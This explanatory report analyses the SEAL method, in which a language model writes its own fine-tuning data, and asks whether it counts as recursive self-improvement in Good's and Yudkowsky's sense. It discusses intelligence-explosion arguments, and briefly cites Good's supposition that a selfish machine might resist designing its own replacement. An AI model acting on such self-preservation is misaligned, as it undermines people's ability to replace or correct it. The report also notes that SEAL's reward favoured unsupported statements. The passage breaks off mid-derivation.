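# Whether training a model to write its own training data improves the improver

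## How SEAL trains a model to write its own training data

Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL), a method published in 2025 by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), trains a language model to write text that the same model then trains on. This training might improve the improvement process itself, as in the feedback loop that the statistician I. J. Good and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky described, or it might only supply better input to a fixed learning procedure.

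A language model is a neural network that predicts text piece by piece. It stores what it has learned in billions of numbers called weights, which normally stop changing once a developer releases the model. MIT News' *Teaching large language models how to absorb new knowledge* explains that if a user tells a chatbot something important today, the chatbot won't remember it in the next conversation. Fine-tuning changes the weights again so that the model gives a higher probability to each next word in a set of new example texts. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) does this with less computation by freezing the original weights and training small extra matrices alongside them. Reinforcement learning doesn't need examples to copy. The model makes attempts, each attempt is scored, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

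Fine-tuning a model on a single article teaches it very little of the article's content. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) compare the model to a student preparing for an exam, who often learns more from her own notes than from the raw lecture material. Earlier researchers had found that it helps to have a model restate an article or draw out its implications, and then to fine-tune on that text too. In that work, people chose the style of restatement by hand. SEAL trains the model to find a good style, and scores the text it writes only by how well a model performs after training on it.

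The MIT group calls such a text a self-edit, which is something a model writes to direct its own fine-tuning. A self-edit may consist of training examples, and in some versions it also specifies settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each adjustment moves the weights. When the model produces self-edits from a given passage or task, it is acting as a data-generation policy, or "writer" for short. The update operator is the fixed procedure that turns a self-edit into changed weights, here supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. An inner update is one application of that procedure to a copy of the model. An outer loop of reinforcement learning runs around these inner updates and trains the writer.

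### One passage, step by step

The main experiment uses SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset that Stanford University released in 2016. It contains over 100,000 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia passages. The model is Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small open model that can answer such questions easily when the passage is in its prompt, but much less reliably without it.

One passage describes how indigenous tribes in the Amazon use remote sensing to protect their land from commercial interests, and how members of the Trio tribe map their ancestral territory with handheld GPS devices. SEAL prompts the model to "produce a list of implications derived directly or indirectly from the content". Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen listed two implications. The first was that tribes can use remote sensing and mapping to protect their lands, and the second was that clear boundaries can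 keep commercial ventures out.

The program splits this list at the line breaks into small training documents, one statement per document, and fine-tunes a copy of the model on them and on the passage itself. It then asks the copy, without the passage, what technology protects the tribal lands, which tribe uses GPS devices to map them, and why some tribes use remote sensing. The copy trained on the two-item list gave no answer to the first question and named the wrong tribe for the second. A larger model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, compares each answer with the reference answer from SQuAD and marks it correct or incorrect. The self-edit's score is the share of correct answers.

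A self-edit's score is useful only in comparison with others, so the model writes five different self-edits for each passage. For each self-edit, the program trains and tests three fresh copies of the model, each with a different random seed, and averages their scores. It keeps only the self-edit with the best average. After 50 passages, ordinary fine-tuning trains the original model to produce the winning self-edit for each passage. The next round starts with the resulting model.

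This method of sampling, filtering and imitating is called ReST^EM. EM stands for expectation-maximisation, a statistical procedure that alternates between two steps. Here, one step samples self-edits and scores them, and the other makes the successful ones more probable. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds in the passage experiment, so all the reinforcement learning consisted of imitating a hundred good self-edits. Most of the computation goes into finding them, because each round takes 750 inner updates (50 passages, five self-edits each, three seeds), or about six hours on a pair of high-end graphics processors.

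After the two rounds, the model's list for the Amazon passage had grown from two statements to ten, and the copy that trained on it answered all three questions correctly. Three of the ten statements name threats that the passage does not mention: cattle ranching, illegal gold mining, and the building of roads and dams. None of the ten mentions the Trio tribe, so the copy presumably picked up that name from the passage, which was also in its training material. The reward depends on how well the copy answers the questions, not on whether the statements follow from the passage. The MIT group notes that in other examples the difference between rounds is sometimes harder to see.

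### The objective and the reward

The formal version is short. A task is a pair $(C, \tau)$, where $C$ is the context (the passage) and $\tau$ is the evaluation (the questions with their reference answers). A model with weights $\theta$ reads $C$ and writes a self-edit $SE$. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the self-edit produces new weights:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

The model with weights $\theta'$ then attempts $\tau$, and its result determines a reward $r$. At round $t$, the outer loop tries to minimise

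$$\mathcal{L}_{RL}(\theta_t) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(C,\tau)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{SE\sim LM_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid C)}\big[\,r(SE,\tau,\theta_t)\,\big]\Big]$$

SEAL tries to maximize the average reward over the tasks in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ and the self-edits that the current model would write for each. The reward is 1 if fine-tuning on the self-edit improves the model's performance on $\tau$, and 0 if it does not. For the passages, Zweiger and colleagues use a variant in which the best of the five self-edits receives 1 and the rest receive 0. Only one self-edit is therefore rewarded when all five help, and, as the appendix describes the procedure, one is still rewarded when none help.

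The reward depends on the weights, but no one can differentiate it, since a whole fine-tuning run and a quiz stand between the weights and the score. The MIT group therefore treats the reward as a constant when computing the gradient, the direction in which training should move the weights. Self-edits with a reward of 0 then contribute nothing. Suppose there are $N$ passages with $M$ self-edits each, and let $W$ be the set of winning self-edits, each paired with its passage. The gradient is then approximately

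$$-\frac{1}{NM}\sum_{(C,\,SE)\,\in\,W}\nabla_{\theta}\log p_{\theta}(SE\mid C)$$

where $p_{\theta}(SE\mid C)$ is the probability that the current model writes that self-edit after reading that passage. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning texts would produce the same sum, up to a constant factor, and this is why plain imitation of the winners counts as reinforcement learning here. The group also tried two more elaborate algorithms, PPO and GRPO, and found the training unstable.

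The reward depends on the model's current weights because training on a given list of implications may help one version of the model a good deal and a later version hardly at all. The program therefore has to compute new scores with the current model each round instead of reusing earlier ones.

Three features of this arrangement matter for the rest of this report. First, the program discards the updated copy $\theta'$ after the quiz and returns to $\theta$, which the outer loop changes only by training it to write the winning self-edits. Whatever the copy learned about the Amazon is lost, except for what the winning text contains. A deployed system would memorise that text, but the writer is not trained that way. Popular accounts tend to blur this distinction. MIT News, for example, describes a model that quizzes itself and then memorises the best study sheet, though people wrote the quiz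 questions and another company's model marks the answers.

The writer's input contains the passage but not its own weights, which are far too large to fit. It therefore cannot check, before writing, what the learner has already learned or how a given sentence will affect the learner. If training does adapt the writer to the learner's needs, the information about those needs has to come from the reward, which provides one bit per self-edit.

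Finally, SEAL trains copies of the same model that wrote the self-edits, so each round of the outer loop changes both the writer and the learner. The method does not require this, and Zweiger and colleagues mention a possible version in which a teacher model writes self-edits for a separate student model.

### What the training achieved

The group tested the trained model on 974 questions about 200 passages that the outer loop had not used. In one condition, a separate copy of the model trained on the material for each passage. In the other, a single copy trained on the material for all 200 passages, with five self-edits per passage. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage in view, as reported in the first version of the paper (June 2025).

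| Training material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| Passage only | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, before reinforcement learning | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| Passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| Passage and the model's own implications, after reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 43.8 |

The most widely repeated comparison, the rise from 33.5% to 47.0%, overstates the effect of reinforcement learning. Of those 13.5 points, 6.2 come from having the model write implications at all, which Qwen already does when prompted, before any reinforcement learning. The outer reinforcement learning loop accounts for the other 7.3, which is still a substantial gain from a hundred examples and the better measure of what the training improved. The lead over GPT-4.1's data deserves less weight because it is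 only 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974.

How much the outer loop can improve accuracy also depends on the prompt. When Zweiger and colleagues asked the untrained model for a "long list" of implications instead of a list, accuracy with one passage at a time was 49.3%, and when they asked it to rewrite the passage in a few different ways, accuracy was 49.4%. Both figures are higher than the 47.0% reached after two rounds of reinforcement learning with the original prompt, and changing the prompt took no extra computing. The gains from prompting and reinforcement learning partly add up, since training with the rewriting prompt raised accuracy further, to 55.6%. Across the five prompts tested, the gain after two rounds ranged from 2.5 points for the "long list" to 11.4 for a question-and-answer format, which started lowest.

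The figures for 200 passages are less secure because they later changed. The group released an expanded version of the paper in September 2025 and presented the work at the NeurIPS conference that year. VentureBeat's report on the expanded version gives the same single-passage result as before. For the 200 passages, however, *SPA* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of competing ways to generate training data, gives an accuracy of 58.2% with SEAL's five self-edits per passage, not 43.8%. A secondary summary, SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* (2025), lists the same 58.2% for SEAL and 59.4% for GPT-4.1's data. Neither source explains the 14-point jump. If the 59.4% figure is right, the ranking has reversed, and Qwen learns slightly more from the larger model's text than from text by the model trained to write it. Because that figure comes only from a summary page,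 the reversal is likely rather than established. It would not affect the single-passage gain of 7.3 points, but it would remove the most striking evidence that a model trained this way can write better training data for itself than any outsider can.

The second experiment concerns skill instead of facts. It uses puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must find the rule that turns one grid into the other. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, is very small and has no special training on such puzzles. An earlier study by Akyürek and colleagues found that a model does better if it is first fine-tuned on the puzzle's own examples, along with variations made by rotating, flipping or resizing the grids. SEAL lets the model choose the training recipe, which people had chosen in the earlier study.

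The self-edit in this experiment is a short form rather than prose. The model chooses whether to include each of four kinds of added example, a learning rate, the number of passes through the data, and whether to train on all of the text or only on the answers. Ready-made functions then produce the examples and carry out the fine-tuning. For each of 11 training puzzles, the model proposed 15 such configurations. The outer loop needed only one round, in which it reinforced the configurations that led to a correct solution, leaving out any that needed more than 375 training steps.

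On eight further puzzles with five configurations each, 8 of the 40 configurations (20%) succeeded before the reinforcement learning and 29 (72.5%) succeeded after it. Without any fine-tuning, the model solved none of the puzzles. The human-designed recipe reached 100%, partly because the researchers kept only puzzles that the small model could solve under the best human settings.

This jump is much larger than the one on SQuAD, but it rests on much less evidence, only forty configurations over eight hand-picked puzzles. More importantly, Zweiger and colleagues note in passing that the human recipe was the same for every puzzle, so a small training set is enough for learning "a fixed self-edit". The model may therefore have learned to repeat one good configuration. It could also have reached the same 72.5% success rate by choosing settings to suit each puzzle, so the rate doesn't show which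 it learned. Pari told VentureBeat that the team had not yet tested whether the skill transfers to entirely new domains or to other model architectures.

### Which part is the improver

An improver is whatever produces the improvement, and three parts of SEAL could fit that definition. Whether SEAL "improves the improver" depends largely on which part the term refers to.

The narrowest candidate for the improver is the update operator, the procedure that changes the learner's weights. In the passage experiment, reinforcement learning leaves this procedure unchanged. The researchers chose its settings by trying several learning rates, numbers of passes and LoRA matrix sizes, and the writer has no influence over them. In the puzzle experiment, the self-edit includes the learning rate and the number of passes, but the model only picks values for settings that the researchers made available.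 It cannot add a setting or replace gradient descent with another method.

Together, the writer and the operator form a system that takes in a passage and returns a model that can answer more questions about it. With the operator held fixed, the system's accuracy on new passages rose from 39.7% to 47.0%. Training a system so that it learns better from later data is usually called meta-learning, and the MIT group uses the term for its own method. But the operation $\mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$ starts from the weights and the self-edit, and the outer loop changes both because the writer and the learner are the same model. Some of the 7.3-point gain could therefore come from a learner that has become easier to teach rather than from better text. The conditions in the table do not separate these two effects.

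The outer loop improves the writer. People designed all of it: the ReST^EM procedure, the prompt, the five samples per passage, the rule of keeping the best one, and the SQuAD questions used to judge them. None of this changes during training. But the loop draws its candidates from the writer it is training, so after a successful round it selects among better self-edits than before.

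## What Good and Yudkowsky meant by a machine that improves itself

I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, expected in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. Later writers usually quote the version in his 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good died in 2009, and Yudkowsky set out most of his own account in 2008. Neither was writing about SEAL, so applying their ideas to it is an inference.

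### Good's argument

In 1965, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that leaves human intelligence far behind.

An ultraintelligent machine is by definition better than everyone at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. This shows only that it designs better machines than people do, whereas an explosion requires it to design a machine better than itself. That is easy to argue for the first generation. If the first ultraintelligent machine was the best that people could build, a much better designer should be able to improve on it. It is harder to argue for later generations. The second machine is a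 better designer than the first, but it also has to improve on a better machine, and each generation might improve on the last by less.

Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that many people have since questioned Good's "unquestionably". He quotes the philosopher David Chalmers on the premise that would keep the process going, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increasing the designers' intelligence by a given amount increases the intelligence of the systems they can design by the same amount. Good's argument contains no such premise, and he gives no explicit criterion for telling a loop that sustains itself from one that runs down.

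*The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), an earlier essay, describes the loop in more detail. Good imagines starting with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard and scaling it up to a baby, then to a baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, explain how it is built, and have it design a successor that is larger and much cheaper to run for its size. Because a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, Good suggests letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. He thus treats building a successor and changing oneself as two routes to the same result. He admits that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, though he doubts it, and guesses that all this would happen in 1978.

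SEAL falls far short of the machine that Good describes. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't surpass people at machine design, and in SEAL it designs nothing larger than a list of statements about a passage. Good's conclusion therefore doesn't apply to SEAL, and only the form of his loop can be compared. In both, the output of one stage helps make the system that does the next stage's work.

An endnote to the 1962 essay comes closer to what SEAL does. In it, Good asks when a machine should reinforce itself. He suggests that a machine sorting objects into classes should look at properties it did not use in the sorting. If the members of a class also resemble each other in those properties, the machine should reinforce the process that produced the classes. SEAL's reward includes a similar check, because it scores a self-edit with questions the writer did not see. But the endnote is about learning to classify,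 and Good does not connect it to machines that design machines.

### Yudkowsky's five levels

Yudkowsky took up the missing criterion in a series of blog posts in late 2008. He was debating the economist Robin Hanson about whether an AI could improve its own abilities very quickly, and the posts from both sides appear in Hanson and Yudkowsky's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). ("Foom" is their word for a sudden, very fast rise in capability.)

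In the post "Recursive Self-Improvement", Yudkowsky observes that before anyone could solve a practical problem such as designing a bridge, evolution had to produce human brains, people had to develop science, and scientists had to work out how gravity behaves. He sorts these contributions into five levels and admits the boundaries are semi-arbitrary.

| Level | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
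| Metacognitive | The process that builds the thinker | Natural selection for humans; programmers for an AI, and perhaps later the AI itself |
| Cognitive | The thinker's own basic algorithms | The circuitry of the visual cortex |
| Metaknowledge | Knowledge of how to find things out | Science, mathematics |
| Knowledge | Facts and theories | How gravity works |
| Object level | Particular problems | Building a bridge |

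Yudkowsky calls this a causal tree with the metacognitive level at its root. Changes nearer the root have greater effects because they affect every level that depends on them. A better bridge helps the people who cross one river, while a better theory of materials helps with every bridge. A better scientific method helps with every theory, and a better brain would help with all of these, as well as with inventing scientific methods.

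Yudkowsky's favourite evidence for the power of the cognitive level is the comparison between humans and chimpanzees. The human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, yet four chimpanzees can't replace one human scientist. He thinks people underrate this level because they can't observe their own brain algorithms, so they credit the knowledge and methods they do notice. The comparison shows that the cognitive level matters a great deal, but not that every change at that level matters more than any change lower down. For example, a slightly better memory might well have done less for humanity than the invention of writing.

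For Yudkowsky, recursion occurs when an AI takes on the redesign of its own cognitive algorithms as an object-level problem. In his example, someone asks a sophisticated AI for a chess program, and the AI writes one without changing its own abilities. A request for a better way of storing and retrieving memories than some algorithm X looks like much the same kind of task. But if the AI uses X for its own memory, it can install the improved version in itself and benefit from it on whatever problem it works on next.

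Hanson asked why the word "recursive" should apply so narrowly, since many innovations have widened the range of things that people can usefully change. Yudkowsky answered that inventing agriculture and using it to support more inventors differs from rewriting one's own source code, even if the two turn out to have similar effects. Farming did not change the rules by which human brains learn. Hanson replied that anyone can describe a new thing as unprecedented or as one more example of something familiar, and that the real issue is which description is more useful.

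Their disagreement carries over to SEAL, because fine-tuning changes a model's weights, which hold both what the model knows and how it processes text. Yudkowsky noted that the line between the two blurs in an AI in theory, though people can often draw it in practice. Drawing it for SEAL's changes would show which level they belong to.

### Adding a recursion

Yudkowsky also gives a short mathematical description of the difference that recursion makes. To add a recursion to a process is to replace

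$$y = F(t) \qquad\text{with}\qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = F(y)$$

where $y$ is the total output so far and $t$ is time. In the equation on the left, output depends only on how long the process has been running. In the one on the right, the speed at which output grows depends on how much there already is.

His example is a bond that pays \$10 a year. An owner who spends the interest has received \$10 after one year and \$20 after two, so $y = mt$ with $m = 10$. An owner who uses each payment to buy more bonds gets $dy/dt = my$, where $m$ is now the interest rate. Starting from $y = 1$, the solution is $y = e^{mt}$, which is compound interest.

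Recursion is not always as powerful as the bond example suggests, because the outcome depends on $F$. If $F(y) = e^y$ and $y$ starts at zero, the solution is $y = -\ln(1-t)$, which reaches infinity at $t = 1$. If $F$ is constant, output grows linearly, as it would without feedback. If each improvement uses up some of the remaining opportunities, $F$ might shrink as $y$ rises, for instance as $F(y) = r(L - y)$. Growth then slows as $y$ approaches the limit $L$.

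The entry on *recursive self improvement* in the wiki of LessWrong, the forum where Yudkowsky's posts now appear, omits this point. It states that an agent that improves its ability to make self-improvements will get exponentially more from each step than from the one before, which holds only for some choices of $F$. It also lists neural networks among the designs for which self-improvement would be harder, because nobody built them for that purpose.

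Yudkowsky doesn't think solving such equations can describe a real self-improving AI. He uses them to argue that past trends are a poor guide to a future that contains a new feedback loop. He also expects a long chain of such processes that feeds back into itself either to level off or to grow explosively, since only finely tuned diminishing returns would produce anything in between. He offers no proof of this judgement about which curves are likely. Hanson found the predicted speed the hardest part to believe.

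### The compiler that compiles itself

Yudkowsky's clearest example of a flatline is an optimising compiler. A compiler translates the source code people write into instructions a machine can run, and an optimising compiler also rearranges those instructions so the program runs faster. Programmers can write such a compiler in the language it compiles and then run it on its own source code. The result is a faster compiler, which they could run on the same source code again.

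The second run brings no further improvement. An optimising compiler must preserve the logic of the program it translates, so the faster compiler makes the same decisions as the slow one and produces the same output. The first run made the compiler faster, perhaps by 50%, but no better at improving programs.

Yudkowsky then considers a compiler for which speed does make a difference. Suppose that there are more possible optimisations than the compiler has time to try, so that it stops at a deadline and uses whatever it has found. A faster version gets through more of them before the deadline. Let $s(n)$ be the compiler's speed after $n$ rounds, with $s(0) = 1$ for the original, and suppose that the original finds a 20% speed-up. Yudkowsky assumes, unrealistically as he says, that the speed-up is proportional to the amount of searching. Each round starts again from the same source code, so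 the new speed is always 1 plus whatever speed-up the current version can find:

$$s(n+1) = 1 + 0.2\,s(n)$$

This gives $s(1) = 1.2$, then $s(2) = 1 + 0.2 \times 1.2 = 1.24$, then $s(3) = 1.248$. The speed stops changing when $s = 1 + 0.2s$, or $s = 1/0.8 = 1.25$. The compiler's feedback loop raises the gain from 20% to 25%. The change in each round is $0.8\,(1.25 - s(n))$, so this is a step-by-step version of the equation in which growth stops at $L$.

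In percentage points, the successive gains are 20, 4 and 0.8, and each is a fifth of the one before. This ratio is the strength of the loop, or $k$. If the first gain is $g$ and $k$ stays constant, the total gain is

$$g\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots) = \frac{g}{1-k} \qquad \text{for } k < 1$$

A first gain of 20% leads to a total gain of 25% when $k$ is 0.2, 40% when $k$ is 0.5, and 200% when $k$ is 0.9. A loop with $k$ below 1 levels off, but the total can be several times the first gain. At $k = 1$ every round adds another 20 points without end, and above 1 each round adds more than the last.

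In the compiler example, the first gain and $k$ are both 0.2, but only because Yudkowsky assumed that the speed-up is proportional to the amount of searching. In general, we can't infer $k$ from the size of the first gain. SEAL's 7.3-point gain from reinforcement learning is a total over two rounds, which would be compatible with almost any value of $k$.

Yudkowsky takes the letter $k$ from nuclear engineering, where it is the average number of new neutrons produced by the fissions one neutron causes. In December 1942, at the University of Chicago, Enrico Fermi's team drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of a pile of uranium and graphite, six inches at a time. Each time, the neutron count climbed for a while and then levelled off at a higher value, because $k$ had risen but was still below 1. After Fermi ordered the rod pulled out another twelve inches, $k$ reached 1.0006. The count then doubled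 every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down after 28 minutes.

Before the final step, the neutron count had risen repeatedly, but only because someone moved the rod each time. Developers who keep adjusting a system's prompt or training can produce the same pattern in its test scores, so a series of improvements alone is not evidence that one improvement is causing the next.

Fermi's pile also shows that the speed of growth depends on how long each round takes, as well as on $k$, which gives the growth per round. About 0.6% of the neutrons come out late, after the fission products decay, and the chain reaction depended on them. If the pile had reached a $k$ of 1.0006 without these late neutrons, the neutron count would have doubled every tenth of a second.

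### EURISKO and the computer mouse

The compiler can change its speed but not its logic. EURISKO, a program the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built in the 1980s, could change much more. It applied heuristics, or rules of thumb, to tasks such as laying out computer chips and designing fleets for the war game Traveller. It became champion at Traveller without having played a human before.

Some of EURISKO's heuristics suggested new heuristics, and these metaheuristics applied to all the others, including themselves. EURISKO started with a rule to investigate extreme cases and moved on to investigating cases close to the extremes. Lenat reported that most of the conceptual effort had gone into finding a way to write heuristics that could modify each other without constantly breaking. In 2008 Yudkowsky thought EURISKO might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, and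 in one respect more recursive than human beings.

EURISKO nevertheless stopped improving. The modified metaheuristics worked noticeably better and even made some further changes to themselves, but each improvement led to too few new ones. Lenat helped the program prune its heuristics, but eventually he couldn't improve it further either. Yudkowsky attributes this to a lack of insight, by which he means abstract knowledge about where good solutions are likely to be. EURISKO's changes were either blind or made by simple rules, and such changes seldom produce a better way of making changes.

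Lenat, as Hanson reports it, concluded instead that AI researchers overrate architecture and that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little. He therefore spent the following decades on Cyc, a project to write down common-sense knowledge by hand. Hanson found this reasonable, but Yudkowsky thought Cyc contained almost no real knowledge.

The history of one program isn't enough to show whether Yudkowsky or Lenat was right, but the answer matters for SEAL. If Yudkowsky was right, the learning process limits a self-improving system, and better data will help only a little. If Lenat was right, the limit is the supply of usable knowledge, and a model that learns to write better training material for itself is addressing the problem that held EURISKO back. A supporter of SEAL could add that the model writes this material itself, whereas people had to type in Cyc's knowledge.

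At the start of the debate, Hanson had raised another case, that of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make people better at solving problems, including the problem of building better computer tools. His team pursued this for years, and in 1968 it demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Hanson asked why a team with tools for improving its own tools had not pulled far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky's short answer was that "a computer mouse isn't recursive enough", though he added that things might have gone differently if each click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point.

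His longer answer is that two things weaken a loop of this kind. First, a tool may help with only a small part of the work. Suppose Engelbart expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated by a factor of ten how much of their intellectual effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain is then 2%, because the software doesn't help writers come up with good ideas. Second, the group may produce only a small part of the progress it depends on. If 99% of the technology it uses comes from outside, a 50% increase in its own output speeds up total progress by half a percent.

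Hanson objected that office workers with modern computers are surely much more than 10% more productive than their predecessors in 1950. Yudkowsky did not dispute that they are far better at some tasks. He replied that a feedback loop depends on "the degree of reinvestable improvement", meaning the part of a gain that helps to make the next tool. A large improvement in office work could help very little with that.

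### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In 2013, Yudkowsky returned to the question these examples share and put it in more economic terms. He asked about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional mental work a system gets back when it invests its mental work in becoming a better thinker. He described three possible answers and treated them as points on a spectrum.

In the "intelligence fizzle", $k$ is below 1. The argument for it is that on many problems in computer science, each further step in performance requires a multiple of the computing power that the last one did. An investment of work $w$ then yields a return of only $\log(w)$, and reinvesting that return yields $\log(w + \log(w))$. For $w = 1000$, the return rises from about 6.908 to about 6.915, and further rounds leave it at 6.915. Reinvesting the returns makes almost no difference because they are so small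 next to the original investment.

In the "intelligence combustion", $k$ is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy over many decades. AI systems would speed up growth gradually, because each one contributes only a little to the total. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Hanson, but notes that Hanson has not confirmed it. In the "intelligence explosion", $k$ is well above 1 and the rounds are short. Yudkowsky thinks this is the most likely outcome for an AI that can rewrite its own algorithms. He argues that successive advances in hominid brains did not take evolution longer and longer, and that humanity has made all its progress so far without being able to reinvest any of it in better brains.

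Both of Yudkowsky's arguments are about natural selection and human history, and neither involves a machine that rewrites itself. He calls the size of the returns an open problem and asks for models that historical evidence could refute. He does not claim to know the value of $k$ for any AI system.

A system's $k$ can also change. Fermi's pile became more reactive as the team added bricks, although the uranium atoms behaved as before. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky suggests that an AI improving itself very slowly could cross the threshold just by getting much more computing power. $k$ can also fall when a system uses up the easy improvements, as it did with EURISKO. A low $k$ in an experiment with a small model would therefore not rule out a higher one in a larger model, and a promising value in the early rounds might not last.

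### Level, reinvestment and strength

Yudkowsky's examples fail in different ways, and the differences suggest three questions to ask about any process that is supposed to improve itself. The division into three questions is this report's own reading, since Yudkowsky does not set out such a test in these posts.

Level refers to whether a change acts on skill at some task or on the process that produces changes. Reinvestment refers to whether the system uses the gain to make its next improvement. Strength refers to how much further improvement each unit of improvement yields, which $k$ measures.

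| Case | Level | Reinvestment | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler with a fixed set of optimisations | Changes its own speed, not its logic | No | Zero |
| Compiler that searches until a deadline | Changes how far it can search | Yes | $k = 0.2$ by assumption |
| Engelbart's tools | Change how people write and edit, not how they think | Slight | Far below 1 |
| EURISKO | Changes the rules that change its rules | Yes | Too low to keep going |
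| Human science | Changes methods of discovery, not brains | Yes | Above 1 by Yudkowsky's estimate |

EURISKO meets the level criterion more clearly than anything else in the table, because it could rewrite even the rules it used to rewrite its rules. It also used its improvements to make further ones, but it failed the strength criterion. A loop can therefore be exactly the kind Yudkowsky describes and still stop producing gains, so showing that SEAL changes the process of improvement would not show that its gains will continue.

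Science is the opposite case. Yudkowsky says human brains have stayed roughly constant for ten thousand years, so science has never changed the level he considers most important after natural selection. Yet he estimates that knowledge has led to more knowledge throughout that time, with a $k$ above 1. If SEAL turned out to improve only the data it learns from and not its learning procedure, that would count against calling it recursive in Yudkowsky's sense, but its gains could still build on one another.

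## The case that the training improves the improver

Zweiger and colleagues say their goal with SEAL is for a model "to learn *how to learn* efficiently from task contexts". They also expect the method to give future AI agents a form of "structured self-modification", in which an agent finishes a task, writes a self-edit about what happened, and trains on it to change its own weights. Both descriptions make sense only if the model that writes the self-edits is part of the improver.

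### The whole route from passage to weights

Suppose two copies of Qwen receive the same new passage. The first writes two vague implications, the second writes ten specific ones, and the same update operator then trains each copy on its own list. The second copy will probably answer more questions afterwards. Someone who saw only the passage going in and the changed model coming out would say that the second copy is better at learning. On this view, the improver is the whole route from a passage to new weights:

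$$C \;\longrightarrow\; SE \;\longrightarrow\; \theta' = \mathrm{SFT}(\theta, SE)$$

The update operator is only the last step, and the outer loop changes an earlier step, how the model gets from $C$ to $SE$.

People usually talk about human learning this way. A student who finds that writing practice questions works better than rereading has become a better learner, even though her brain cells still form connections by the same chemistry.

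SEAL's results fit this description fairly well. Some topics in the test passages also came up in the outer loop, but the passages themselves did not, so the 7.3-point gain can't come from remembering them. The results table has no row for the trained model before it studies the new passages, so the outer loop could have made the model slightly better at answering questions in general. That seems unlikely to explain much of the gain, since the model had practised writing lists of implications, not answering questions.

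The test on 200 passages provides some further evidence because it used a different training procedure. With one passage, the program trains on the statements one at a time, for ten passes. With 200, it keeps each list of statements whole and trains in batches of eight, for three passes. The outer loop had rewarded the writer only under the first procedure, yet accuracy under the second still rose by 2.8 points in the first version of the paper. This gain is smaller than the one under the first procedure, and the figures for this test later changed. If the gain holds up, the writer learned something about good study material that isn't specific to one set of training settings.

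In the puzzle experiment, the model also shapes the update itself by choosing the learning rate and which parts of the text count towards the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce.

A critic could reply that the model writes better notes but still learns from them by the same procedure. To answer this, someone who argues that the training improves the improver has to show that choosing the data can have the same effect as changing the update rule.

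### Choosing the data can amount to choosing the update

In his published debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky considers what it would take to turn an average computer user into someone like Engelbart. He thinks it would probably require rewiring the user's brain directly, and he doubts that "any sense input or motor interaction" could do it. That is plausible for people, since no author controls how a book changes a reader's brain. But training text changes a neural network's weights by a known formula, and in a simple enough model, whoever chooses the data can bring about any change in the weights.

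Take a model with a list of weights $w$ that receives a list of numbers $x$ and predicts $w \cdot x$, meaning that it multiplies each weight by the matching number and adds up the results. If the correct answer is $y$, let the loss be $\tfrac{1}{2}(w \cdot x - y)^2$. One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ gives

$$w' = w - \eta\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

The expression in brackets is the model's error, which is a single number. The weights therefore always move along the line of $x$, and $y$ determines how far they move and which way. To move the weights by some chosen amount $\delta$, we can train on the single example

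$$x = \delta, \qquad y = w \cdot \delta + \frac{1}{\eta}$$

The error is then $-1/\eta$, the two factors of $\eta$ cancel, and $w' = w + \delta$ exactly.

For instance, let the weights be $w = (1, 0)$, the desired change $\delta = (0, 2)$ and the step size $\eta = 0.1$. The training example is then $x = (0, 2)$ with $y = w \cdot \delta + 1/\eta = 0 + 10 = 10$. The model predicts 0, so its error is $-10$. The step is $0.1 \times 10 \times (0, 2) = (0, 2)$, and the new weights are $(1, 2)$.

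After this step the model predicts 4 for the same input, not 10. We chose 10 because it produces a step of the right length, not because we wanted the model to learn it as the answer. The example therefore serves to control the update rather than to state a fact.

Suppose a better learning rule would have moved the weights from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 2)$. A writer that can work out this change can get plain gradient descent to make it by supplying the example above. The same is true for any other rule, because every rule produces some change $\delta$, and we can always construct an example that makes gradient descent produce the same change. In this model, a fixed rule with freely chosen data can do whatever a better rule could do. The intelligence that would have gone into the better rule is in the writer instead, which is a good reason to count the writer as part of the improver.

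Researchers study this under the name of machine teaching, which starts from a learner and a goal and asks for the best training data. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, consider a student that runs a fixed algorithm and a teacher that supplies one example at a time. If $w^*$ stands for the weights that the teacher wants and $g$ for the gradient that an example produces, the squared distance to the goal after one step is

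$$\|w' - w^*\|^2 = \|w - w^*\|^2 + \eta^2\,\|g\|^2 - 2\eta\,(w - w^*)\cdot g$$

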